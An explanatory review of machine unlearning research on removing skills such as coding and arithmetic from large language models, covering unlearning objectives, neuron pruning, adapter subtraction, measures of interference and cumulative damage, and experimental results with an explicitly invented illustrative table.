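# Removing several skills from a large language model: interference, cumulative damage and the survival of general knowledge

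## What removing a skill means and how the damage is measured

Skill removal means trying to take one ability, such as writing computer code or solving arithmetic problems, out of a trained large language model without changing its other abilities. A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers adjusted during training. At each training step, gradient descent shifts the weights slightly to make the true next token in the training text more probable. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. Any further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning.

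An edit aimed at one skill can easily damage another, because developers do not assign skills to particular weights, and whatever lets a model add fractions overlaps with whatever lets it recall capital cities or finish a sentence in French. A second removal acts on a model that the first has already changed. It may undo part of the first removal, and it may do more or less damage than it would have done to the intact model. Interference is any such effect of one removal on the success or side effects of another.

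### Skills, facts and memorised texts

Results for one kind of target may not apply to another. A memorised text is a passage that the model can reproduce word for word. A fact is a single piece of information, such as the height of Mount Everest, that the model can state in many wordings. A skill is a procedure that works on inputs the model has never seen. For example, a model that can subtract can work out 7,412 − 3,968 without having seen that problem before.

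Some direct evidence suggests that models acquire skills and facts differently. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents most affected the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents, and the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, but a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because it showed the method in formulae or code. Computer code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents, so removing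 coding might disturb arithmetic, although shared training material does not prove that the two skills share weights.

The boundary between skill and fact is blurry, though, and arithmetic is hard to place on either side. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a 7-billion-weight model to stop it reciting memorised passages. They deleted the components of its weights that, when changed slightly, had the least effect on its prediction error averaged over many texts. The model recited less, as intended, but it also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions with the relevant text supplied held up. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend partly on narrow, memory-like mechanisms (perhaps for times tables), and an edit aimed at memorised text can unintentionally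 damage a skill.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that knowledge is typically localised, while capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge working together and so are spread more widely through the weights. If that is right, a method that cleanly deletes a hundred biographies may still fail to remove the ability to code. They make this as a general argument, without measuring it, and the arithmetic result suggests that knowledge and capabilities are closer to a continuum than to two separate classes.

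### Why anyone would do this

The best-known reason for removing a skill is to make a model less hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers tried to lower a model's accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions while preserving its general performance. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety gain would justify the harm to general ability.

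Efficiency is a more speculative reason to remove a skill. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, note that specialised tools often beat language models at arithmetic, and ask whether a model could drop such abilities and leave the work to those tools. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, want to control and understand models, and removing a skill can show when and how a model uses it. Privacy and copyright law motivate much of the remaining work. Legal demands usually concern particular records or texts, which probably explains why most long series of removals involve facts or texts and few involve skills.

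Deliberate removal differs from catastrophic forgetting, which is the accidental loss of old abilities during new training, as when a developer fine-tunes a model on medical notes and its French deteriorates. In a removal, someone chooses the target in advance, and its loss counts as success. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), however, uses "catastrophic forgetting" for the collapse of a model's general usefulness under repeated deliberate removals, which is a form of the cumulative damage defined below.

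### Unlearning, blocking and separate modules

Methods for removing a skill fall into three families. Unlearning changes the weights of an already trained model. Blocking leaves the weights alone and adds a check at run time that stops or alters the output. Key Space Detection, for example, halts an answer when the model's internal activity falls in a region typical of the unwanted skill. Methods in the third family, such as gradient routing, steer each kind of data into its own part of the network during pretraining so that developers can later delete that part. SISA training, an older related method, splits the data into shards and trains a sub-model on each. A deletion request then requires retraining only the sub-models trained on the data to be deleted, but Lizzo and Heck judge the approach rarely practical for modern language models because of its special training pipeline and storage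 needs.

"Unlearning" is a contested word. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve it for deleting the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data. On their definition, the unlearned model must be approximately indistinguishable from one that developers retrained without that part:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ is the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure produces, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ is the distribution that retraining on the remaining data produces, and $\tau$ is the tolerated distance between them. This definition is hard to apply to a skill such as coding, because no definite list of documents corresponds to the skill. Other researchers therefore define the target by examples of the capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses as its ideal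 an "oracle" model that never learned the unwanted capability.

The broader usage is more practical for skills, and the experiments mostly follow it. But Yoon and colleagues' point about evidence holds under either usage. For example, a developer may have to remove the effect of some unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. A model that fails on exactly those problems may still solve many others with the ability it gained from the solutions. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, similarly discuss findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress its expression.

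### What the main objectives tell the optimiser to do

Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective. They use a forget set $D_f$, which exemplifies what should go, and usually a retain set $D_r$, which exemplifies what should stay. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The ordinary training loss on a data set $D$ is

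$$L(D,\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is small when the model finds the recorded answers probable. Gradient ascent simply reverses training on the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = -L(D_f,\theta).$$

This quantity has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that in a simple classifier, training pushes on an example about as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer as before. In their language-model experiments, general performance collapsed quickly and the output turned to gibberish.

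Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = -L(D_f,\theta) + L(D_r,\theta).$$

This helps only to the extent that the retain set covers the abilities that matter, and the forget term can still grow unchecked. In *TOFU* (2024), a test in which models must forget facts about fictitious authors, gradient difference and three other basic methods all markedly reduced general performance once the forget set exceeded 1% of the data.

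Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the runaway term with one that levels off. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Differentiating the loss shows why NPO is gentler than gradient ascent. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta=1$, once the probability of an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 and that example barely changes the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. On TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented people, Zhang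 and colleagues got reasonable results with NPO-based methods when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods already struggled at 10%. We can't infer from this how NPO affects a skill, because they tested only the removal of facts.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those on retain-set text near their original values.

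An unlearning objective that works well for one target can work poorly for another. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that an RMU-like objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2–3%, while an objective they built for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. Toxicity is a tendency rather than a skill, but the gap is a reason not to assume that objectives transfer between targets.

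### One after another, or all at once

Sequential removal applies an unlearning procedure $U$ repeatedly, each time to the model left by the step before:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad t = 1,\dots,T,$$

where $M_0$ is the original model and $D_t$ is the forget set for step $t$. Joint removal handles all the targets in a single intervention, $M_{\mathrm{joint}} = U(M_0,\ D_1\cup\dots\cup D_T)$. The WMDP researchers did a version of this by interleaving: one update against biosecurity knowledge, one against cybersecurity knowledge, then round again.

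Joint removal keeps every target in the objective until the end. In a plain sequence that removes coding and then arithmetic, the objective for step 2 includes the arithmetic data but nothing to keep coding suppressed. Training on the retain set might even restore some coding ability. The WMDP researchers found a related problem within a single removal. Their method worked better when the retain set differed clearly in content from the forget set, and they chose general Wikipedia text to keep the model from relearning what they had just removed.

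Barez and colleagues raise a separate concern about removing skills one after another. Each removal typically reduces general performance somewhat, so every later removal starts from an already degraded model and the losses build up. That is plausible, but it leaves open how fast they build up and whether the second removal does more damage than it would have done alone.

### Three measures and an invented example

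Let $s_X(M)$ be the score of model $M$ on test $X$. Write $M_A$ for the model after removing skill A alone, and $M_{AB}$ for the model after removing A and then B. Let $R$ be a test of something the developers want to keep.

Cumulative damage is the total loss on that retained test, always counted from the original model:

$$C_t = s_R(M_0) - s_R(M_t).$$

Rebound is the score on skill A after the removal of B, minus the score just after the removal of A:

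$$\mathrm{Rebound}_A = s_A(M_{AB}) - s_A(M_A).$$

A positive value means that A has partly come back. A negative value means that removing B pushed A down further.

Interaction asks whether the two removals together cost more than their separate costs would suggest. If $\ell_A$, $\ell_B$ and $\ell_{AB}$ are the losses on the retained test from removing A alone, B alone and both,

$$I_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - (\ell_A + \ell_B).$$

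Zero means that the losses simply add up, and a positive value means extra damage.

The following scores are invented, purely to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the general test offers four choices per question.

| Model (invented scores, %) | Coding | Arithmetic | General test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Coding removed | 5 | 70 | 48 |
| Arithmetic removed | 40 | 10 | 45 |
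| Coding removed, then arithmetic | 12 | 8 | 35 |
| Arithmetic removed, then coding | 4 | 22 | 31 |

Removing coding first leaves a coding score of 5, which rebounds by 7 points to 12 after arithmetic is removed. In the opposite order, the arithmetic score rebounds by 12 points, from 10 to 22. Cumulative damage on the general test is 25 points when coding is removed first and 29 points when arithmetic is removed first. Removing coding alone also lowers the arithmetic score from 80 to 70, a side effect that a study of one skill at a time could miss if it tested only general knowledge.

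Removing coding alone lowers the general test score by 12 points and removing arithmetic alone lowers it by 15, so simple addition predicts a loss of 27 for removing both. Removing coding first gives a loss of 25, an interaction of −2, so the combined damage looks slightly smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Removing arithmetic first gives a loss of 29, an interaction of +2.

But points are not the only reasonable scale. Removing coding keeps 48/60, or 80%, of the general score, and removing arithmetic keeps 45/60, or 75%. If each removal took the same proportion of whatever was left, the pair would keep 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the original score, which is 36. The coding-first model scores 35, so on this scale the pair does *more* damage than expected, and the interaction has changed sign. The same comparison in logarithms is

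$$\ln\frac{60}{35} - \ln\frac{60}{48} - \ln\frac{60}{45} \approx +0.03.$$

The sign flips because the ratio method allows for overlap. If the two removals knocked out correct answers independently, one a fifth of the original 60 and the other a quarter, about 3 points would be counted in both losses, though each answer can be lost only once. The apparent saving of 2 points is smaller than this expected overlap, so the ratio method shows extra damage. Dividing every loss by the original 60 would not flip the sign, since it rescales all the terms equally. Only the arithmetic-first order shows extra damage on both scales.

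I_AB is also noisy, because it combines four scores. If a model answers half of 500 test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 2.2 points. With four independent scores like this, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4.5 points. Using the same questions for every model should reduce this, but a measured interaction of 2 points would still be weak evidence of a real one.

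### What the usual tests can and cannot register

MMLU is the usual test of what a model retains after a skill is removed. It has four-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, and researchers treat the score as a proxy for general knowledge. It can detect broad damage to knowledge but often misses damage to writing, because a model can choose the right letter without being able to produce a coherent paragraph. Its subjects include mathematics and computer science, so even a perfectly targeted removal of arithmetic should lower the average score somewhat. A breakdown by subject is much more informative than the average.

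Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which affects any calculation with ratios. Atil and colleagues correct for this by rescaling a score $R$, written as a fraction, to $(R-0.25)/0.75$, so that guessing counts as zero. In the invented example, a fall from 60 to 48 is a fifth of the raw score but about a third of the score above chance. The same correction raises the proportional prediction for the pair of removals from 36 to about 38, which puts the coding-first model's 35 further below the prediction. The guessing score also distorts calculations in points. If each removal alone took a model from 60 to 40, addition would predict a score of 20 for the pair, which is below guessing. A model reduced to guessing would score about 25 and so show a negative interaction, even if it had lost everything.

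GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, which the model answers in free text. Guessing almost never works, so the score can fall close to zero. However, a correct answer requires reading the problem, planning several steps, calculating and stating a final number, and a low score could come from a failure in any of these. A system that replaces every answer with an error message also scores zero, even though the arithmetic is still intact in the model's weights.

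MBPP serves a similar purpose for coding. It consists of short Python problems, and a program gets credit only if it passes the tests. MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests, so it catches more programs that pass by luck or handle only the easy cases. Both require a strict format, so a model that has only started adding stray text around its code may appear to have lost the skill. Neither covers other programming languages, work on large programs or explaining existing code, so a model that scores zero on MBPP may still know a good deal about programming.

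None of these tests can distinguish an absent ability from a suppressed one. To do that, researchers use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the model after the removal and measure how quickly the ability returns. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that reported outcomes depend on such recovery tests, on how researchers construct the target and on which data they retain. Fast relearning suggests that much of the mechanism behind the skill survived, but researchers need to compare the result with a model that never had the skill, because that model might learn it just as quickly. Such a model is expensive to train, and for a skill as widespread in the training text as arithmetic, it may be hard even to specify.

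## Removing coding while trying to keep arithmetic and general text ability

A developer who wants to remove coding and then arithmetic first needs to know how removing coding affects arithmetic. Each experiment in this section removed only one target, so the results show the side effects of a single removal, not the effects of successive removals. Most experiments targeted coding, and several tested arithmetic afterwards.

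### Deleting the neurons that respond to code

Selective pruning, an early method, deletes individual neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tested it on models that are now old, such as Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, with up to 6.9 billion weights. A neuron here is one unit in the middle of a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each token's internal representation separately:

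$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}z + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The vector $z$ comes into the layer, and each entry of $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the activation of one neuron. Most activations are close to zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treated departures from zero as a sign that a neuron is contributing something. If $z_n(d)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $d$ of a data set $D$, and $\bar z_n$ is its average, their four importance functions are

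$$I_{\mathrm{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z_n(d) > 0\}}{|D|}, \qquad I_{\mathrm{abs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} |z_n(d)|,$$

$$I_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} z_n(d)^2}, \qquad I_{\mathrm{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} \big(z_n(d)-\bar z_n\big)^2}.$$

The first counts how often the neuron is active, the second takes the average size of its activation, the third gives extra weight to large activations, and the fourth measures how much the activation varies. They mostly used $I_{\mathrm{abs}}$, which worked most reliably. Each neuron then gets a score that compares the two data sets:

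$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\mathrm{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\mathrm{retain}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6 and goes early. A neuron that averages 3.0 on both scores about 1 and stays much longer, although it is far more active on code.

At each of 50 pruning steps, the program deletes the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. It then recalculates every score on the damaged model, since other neurons sometimes take over the work of deleted ones. After the last step no feed-forward neurons remain, so the result is a curve of possible stopping points rather than one edited model.

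In OPT-6.7B, an 80% loss of accuracy on code came with a loss of about 20% on general text. Stopping earlier, at a 5% loss on general text, gave a loss of about 35% on code. Pochinkov and Schoots also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between. When perplexity on code had risen to 64 times its original value, perplexity on general text had doubled. The removal was selective, but a developer who wanted to keep a useful model would probably not accept that doubling.

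Removing Python while retaining code in many languages was less selective than removing code while retaining general text. Selectivity also depended on how the model was trained. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons reduced accuracy on code by up to 59.6 percentage points more than on general text, compared with up to 46.2 points more in Pythia-1.4B. OPT's developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make removal harder by spreading each ability over more neurons.

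"Accuracy" in these experiments is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess matches the real next token. Pochinkov and Schoots did not run any programs or set any arithmetic problems. They left open whether the pruned models had lost the principles of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out as code. They also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the skill.

### The attempt to spare arithmetic

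In 2025, Li and colleagues tested selective pruning as a baseline for their own methods, Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection, on four models from Gemma-2b to Llama-3-70b. They used MBPP to represent coding and GSM8K to represent arithmetic. Pruning removed arithmetic and spared coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep arithmetic, the model produced nonsense even after they had pruned only 0.01% of the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 46 of roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons.

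They suggest that coding and arithmetic probably share neurons, so deleting the ones for coding breaks both. In support, they show two neurons in Gemma-2b that respond strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, but also to numbers. I would not put much weight on this, because two neurons are a tiny sample and programs contain numbers too.

The scoring rule also makes it less likely that shared neurons explain the damage. Leaving aside $\epsilon$, the score for removing arithmetic is one divided by the score for removing coding, so the two removals start from opposite ends of the same ranked list. A neuron that is equally active on both skills sits in the middle, and neither removal should reach it early. The first 46 neurons removed for coding are those most active on code relative to arithmetic. Shared neurons could still be the cause if activity is a poor guide to importance,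 because a neuron that is rarely active on arithmetic may be essential when it is. Even then, removing neurons that serve only coding and arithmetic should leave the model able to write ordinary sentences, but it produced nonsense.

An earlier result from Pochinkov and Schoots fits the nonsense better. While pruning Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic language, they deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the neurons in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The MMLU score barely changed, from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, it fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. That score is far below what guessing would get, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Pruning attention neurons alone never caused this. They suspect that the second step removed a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which the network needs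 to keep its internal signals at a normal scale.

Such neurons could produce the asymmetry without any shared skill. If they are relatively more active on code, perhaps because of its brackets and line breaks, a coding removal would delete them almost immediately and an arithmetic removal would leave them until the end. Comparing code with arithmetic, rather than with general text as Pochinkov and Schoots did, would make the problem worse because it does not protect the neurons that ordinary prose depends on. Neither team tested this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the coding removal while exempting the few neurons with the largest activations.

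### Machinery that coding and arithmetic share

Better evidence for shared neurons comes from experiments that measured what each neuron does to the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated a neuron's importance as

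$$(a_{\mathrm{alt}} - a_{\mathrm{orig}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a_{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{alt}}$ are its activations on the two prompts and $m$ measures the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron matters on this measure only if its activation changes with the problem and the change would move the answer. A neuron that is merely busy whenever numbers appear does not qualify.

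Among the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, the average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same broad domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. One of the four domains, formal reasoning, covers arithmetic, logic and understanding code. Disrupting the top neurons for one formal task reduced accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0%, compared with 3.0% on tasks about language, physical situations or other people.

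Removing the neurons most important for code would therefore probably damage arithmetic and leave most other abilities alone. But the 32.0% figure is an average over all pairs of formal tasks, including pairs of two arithmetic tasks, so arithmetic may lose less than that when code neurons are removed. The code tasks also tested comprehension through a single predicted token, and a model might need other neurons to write a whole program.

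These results also suggest why the pruning test failed. Han and colleagues disrupted ten times the share of neurons that Li and colleagues had removed when their models began producing nonsense. Yet Han's models stayed fluent when neurons for physical reasoning were disrupted, and losses in other domains were small. Setting the activations to zero gave similar results. Large models can evidently survive the loss of a few hundred or a few thousand neurons if researchers choose them by their effect on a task. The nonsense is therefore more likely to have come from a bad choice of neurons than from heavy sharing between coding and arithmetic, though the two teams used different models.

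Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined calculation more closely in three Llama-3 models. They posed the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons that affected the answer in each format. The three rankings agreed best when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons and that each also uses neurons of its own. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one usually corrected the error. For addition and subtraction, it corrected more than 97% of errors.

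So a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to work out sums inside code without also damaging its arithmetic in word problems. But to write a program that adds two numbers, the model only has to put a plus sign in the right place, because the computer does the sum later. MBPP rarely requires the model to calculate anything, which may help to explain why pruning could remove arithmetic and spare coding. GSM8K, however, requires the model to break a problem into ordered steps and keep track of quantities, as programming does. If arithmetic word problems depend on coding skills more than coding depends on arithmetic, removing arithmetic first would damage coding less than removing coding first damages arithmetic. No experiment here tests that directly.

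### Subtracting the model's own programs

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, also tried to remove coding and keep arithmetic, but by changing the weights gradually. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made their forget set from the model's own answers, reasoning that these reflect what it knows about coding better than someone else's programs do. They searched automatically for instructions that made the model produce working and varied solutions to MBPP problems, and obtained 1,009 different programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original data. They used the training portion of GSM8K as the retain set because of the shared-neuron result of Li and colleagues.

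The method relies on LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. Training one on programs yields a change $\Delta_F$ that makes the model more inclined to write such programs, and subtracting that change pushes the model the other way. Training another on arithmetic yields a change $\Delta_R$, which they add to repair the damage. For coding, they subtracted, added and subtracted again:

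$$\Phi = \Phi_0 - 4\,\Delta_F^{(0)} + 1\,\Delta_R^{(1)} - 0.4\,\Delta_F^{(1)}.$$

Here $\Phi_0$ is the original weights. They trained each new adapter on the model from the previous step. They chose the subtraction weights so that each subtraction either removed at least 90% of the remaining target ability or reduced performance on the retained test by less than it reduced the target ability. The scores after each step were as follows.

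| Step (scores in %) | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 65.9 | 55.3 | 74.37 |
| Subtract 4 × coding adapter | 5.3 | 4.5 | 59.59 |
| Add 1 × arithmetic adapter | 10.6 | 8.5 | 68.23 |
| Subtract 0.4 × new coding adapter | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.05 |

The first subtraction removed most of the coding score and lowered the arithmetic score by almost 15 points. The repair step, which trained the model on a retain set of arithmetic word problems, recovered more than half of that loss but also doubled the score on MBPP, a coding benchmark, from 5.3% to 10.6%. The two skills may depend on some of the same parts of the model, or the extra training may simply have repaired general damage. The second subtraction removed the coding ability that had come back and lowered the arithmetic score by about 3 points.

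Xie and colleagues compared their method with four others. RMU works on the model's internal activations, and DPO trains a model to prefer some answers to others. PEM-external subtracts a single adapter trained on existing data rather than on the model's own answers. Ext-Sub first tries to separate out the part of such an adapter that carries general ability.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (scores in %) | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
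|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 69.3 | 56.6 | 74.37 |
| DPO | 69.8 | 58.5 | 74.45 |
| RMU | 20.6 | 15.9 | 74.60 |
| Ext-Sub | 6.6 | 5.0 | 55.34 |
| PEM-external | 1.9 | 1.3 | 65.20 |
| Reveal and Release | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.05 |

(The original model's coding scores differ slightly between the two tables, as they do in the paper.)

Reveal and Release removed the most coding ability, but it also lowered the arithmetic score by 9.3 points, about an eighth of the original. The standard error of each GSM8K score is about 1.2 points, so the loss is too large to be noise. The much simpler PEM-external came within 2 points of it on both coding tests and kept just as much arithmetic. RMU removed about 70% of the MBPP score with no measurable loss of arithmetic. Only methods that took coding close to zero measurably reduced arithmetic. With one result per method, a developer can't tell whether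 RMU would also have damaged arithmetic if pushed further.

The results on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, show a weakness in the test. Reveal and Release reduced both coding scores to zero, but the GSM8K score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%. Removing coding is unlikely to improve arithmetic by itself. The researchers had trained the retain adapter on GSM8K problems and then tested the model on more of them, so the final score reflects both the arithmetic that survived the removal and what the model learned during the repair. The same must be true to some extent of the Llama model, in which case the removal itself lowered its score by more than the measured 9.3 points.

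Apart from coding itself, the only skill Xie and colleagues tested in the coding experiment was arithmetic, which they had trained the model to keep. They reported no MMLU score or measure of ordinary writing, and they did not try to retrain the coding ability. Their separate experiment on toxic language gives reason to worry about the lack of general tests. In that experiment, PEM-external's single subtraction raised Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.0 to 132.4, which means severe damage to general text. The final Reveal and Release model reached only 5.7, so the repair steps can help a great deal, but coding and arithmetic scores alone would not have shown this difference.

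They also checked whether the coding and arithmetic adapters change the weights in similar directions. Comparing the eight main output directions of each adapter gave a similarity of about 0.04, which they describe as nearly orthogonal on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight directions, their formula can't exceed $1/\sqrt{8}\approx 0.35$, even for identical sets, but 0.04 is still low. Subtracting the coding adapter nevertheless lowered the arithmetic score by 15 points. Two changes in different directions can still interfere, because both alter the same network and a large enough change in any direction can disrupt it. Low similarity between adapters therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer can remove one skill safely.

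### Which abilities fall together

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) ran a broader experiment that removed kinds of text instead of a named skill. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, they made Llama-2-7B unlearn 48 kinds of text, one at a time, starting from the original model each time. The kinds ranged from Wikipedia and books to single programming languages and solutions that use a particular algorithm. The researchers then ran 31 standard tests on each resulting model to find out which abilities depend on the same material.

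Their method runs gradient ascent on the target text until perplexity on other text rises above its starting level, then trains on a fresh sample of that other text to bring it back down. It repeats these steps until the target text is as hard for the edited model to predict as a scrambled version was for the original model. They made the scrambled version by cutting the target text into short pieces and shuffling them, which preserves the vocabulary but destroys the meaning.

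In a check on mathematical articles from Wikipedia, the damage faded with distance from the target but did not stop at a clear boundary. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics, nearly doubled on physics, and rose by about 40% on chemistry, 23% on biology and 21% on economics. It also rose by 12% on history and 15% on psychology, although Zhao and colleagues describe both, along with law and linguistics, as unaffected. Only linguistics stayed almost level.

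The table below shows some of their results for code and other text. HumanEval is another set of short Python problems, and Natural Questions contains factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Text removed from Llama-2-7B (scores in %) | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.0 | 12.80 | 16.45 | 19.20 | 45.89 |
| Python | 0.0 | 0.61 | 14.94 | 7.89 | 43.85 |
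| HTML | 0.8 | 14.63 | 14.71 | 17.26 | 45.47 |
| GitHub (all code) | 14.4 | 1.22 | 12.59 | 1.00 | 40.86 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.6 | 0.00 | 13.42 | 1.08 | 46.37 |
| Divide-and-conquer algorithms | 6.2 | 0.00 | 11.90 | 16.62 | 45.06 |
| Wikipedia | 17.6 | 15.24 | 17.36 | 11.02 | 43.75 |

Unlearning Python text came closest to removing coding. Both coding scores fell almost to zero, while the GSM8K score fell by only 1.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from noise. The side effect was milder than in Reveal and Release, perhaps because the repair text was broad. But Llama-2-7B initially solved only about one in six GSM8K problems, so its score had little room to fall, and the result may not hold for stronger models.

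Coding and arithmetic were harder to separate when the removed skill was algorithms than when it was Python. Zhao and colleagues separately removed solutions for 17 kinds of algorithm, with each problem written in several programming languages and in pseudocode. In all 17 cases, MBPP fell to between 6% and 10% and GSM8K to between 11% and 13.5%, while MMLU stayed within a point of its original value. They conclude that the model understands algorithms independently of any one language and that mathematics and coding are closely related. But the results are suspiciously uniform. Removing solutions about binary trees lowered GSM8K the most, even though grade-school arithmetic doesn't involve binary trees. The algorithm data sets, GSM8K and MBPP all present a short problem followed by a worked solution, so the removals may have partly damaged the model's tendency to answer problems in that format.

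The reported correlations also suggest a modest link between coding and mathematics. Across the 48 removals, the change in coding scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the change in GSM8K scores, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero for a sample of that size. The correlation was 0.37 with MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and 0.57 with tests on long documents. Particular kinds of text did, however, affect both coding and basic arithmetic.

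Natural Questions is the most important column for general text ability. Removing the GitHub code cut that score from 19.2% to 1.0%, and removing Python cut it to 7.9%. Code is an unlikely source of facts about history or geography, and the MMLU scores suggest that most of the knowledge survived, so the edits probably damaged the way the model gives free-form answers. In the most extreme case, Zhao and colleagues removed Stack Exchange's question-and-answer pages, and the MMLU score rose slightly while Natural Questions fell to about 1% and DROP, a test of reading and counting, fell from 30.8% to 2.2%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen no side effects.

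The two coding tests sometimes disagreed just as badly. Removing HTML destroyed the MBPP score and left HumanEval intact, while removing GitHub code did nearly the opposite. Both tests measure Python ability, so at least some of these collapses must reflect how each test presents problems and extracts answers. This is a reason to distrust claims of removing coding that rest only on MBPP and MBPP+, which use the same programming problems.

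### Losing syntax along with a few snippets

Unlearning a small amount of code can also remove coding skill by accident. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (AAAI 2026), Jiang, Dong and colleagues tried to remove particular texts from a model while keeping its ability to program. One of their forget sets contained 100 code files that stood in for copyrighted work. They applied four existing methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to CodeLlama-7B, a model built for programming. All four reached about 90% on the measure of forgetting, but at the point of best forgetting, the model's success rate on HumanEval was almost zero.

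Some of the damaged models gave no code, some repeated a common token such as a line break, and some wrote code with syntax errors. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to the methods lowering the probability of every token in a snippet. Most tokens in a copyrighted file are brackets, keywords and common phrases that any program needs. Unlike a sentence, which is usually still readable with a word missing, a program doesn't run if a bracket is missing.

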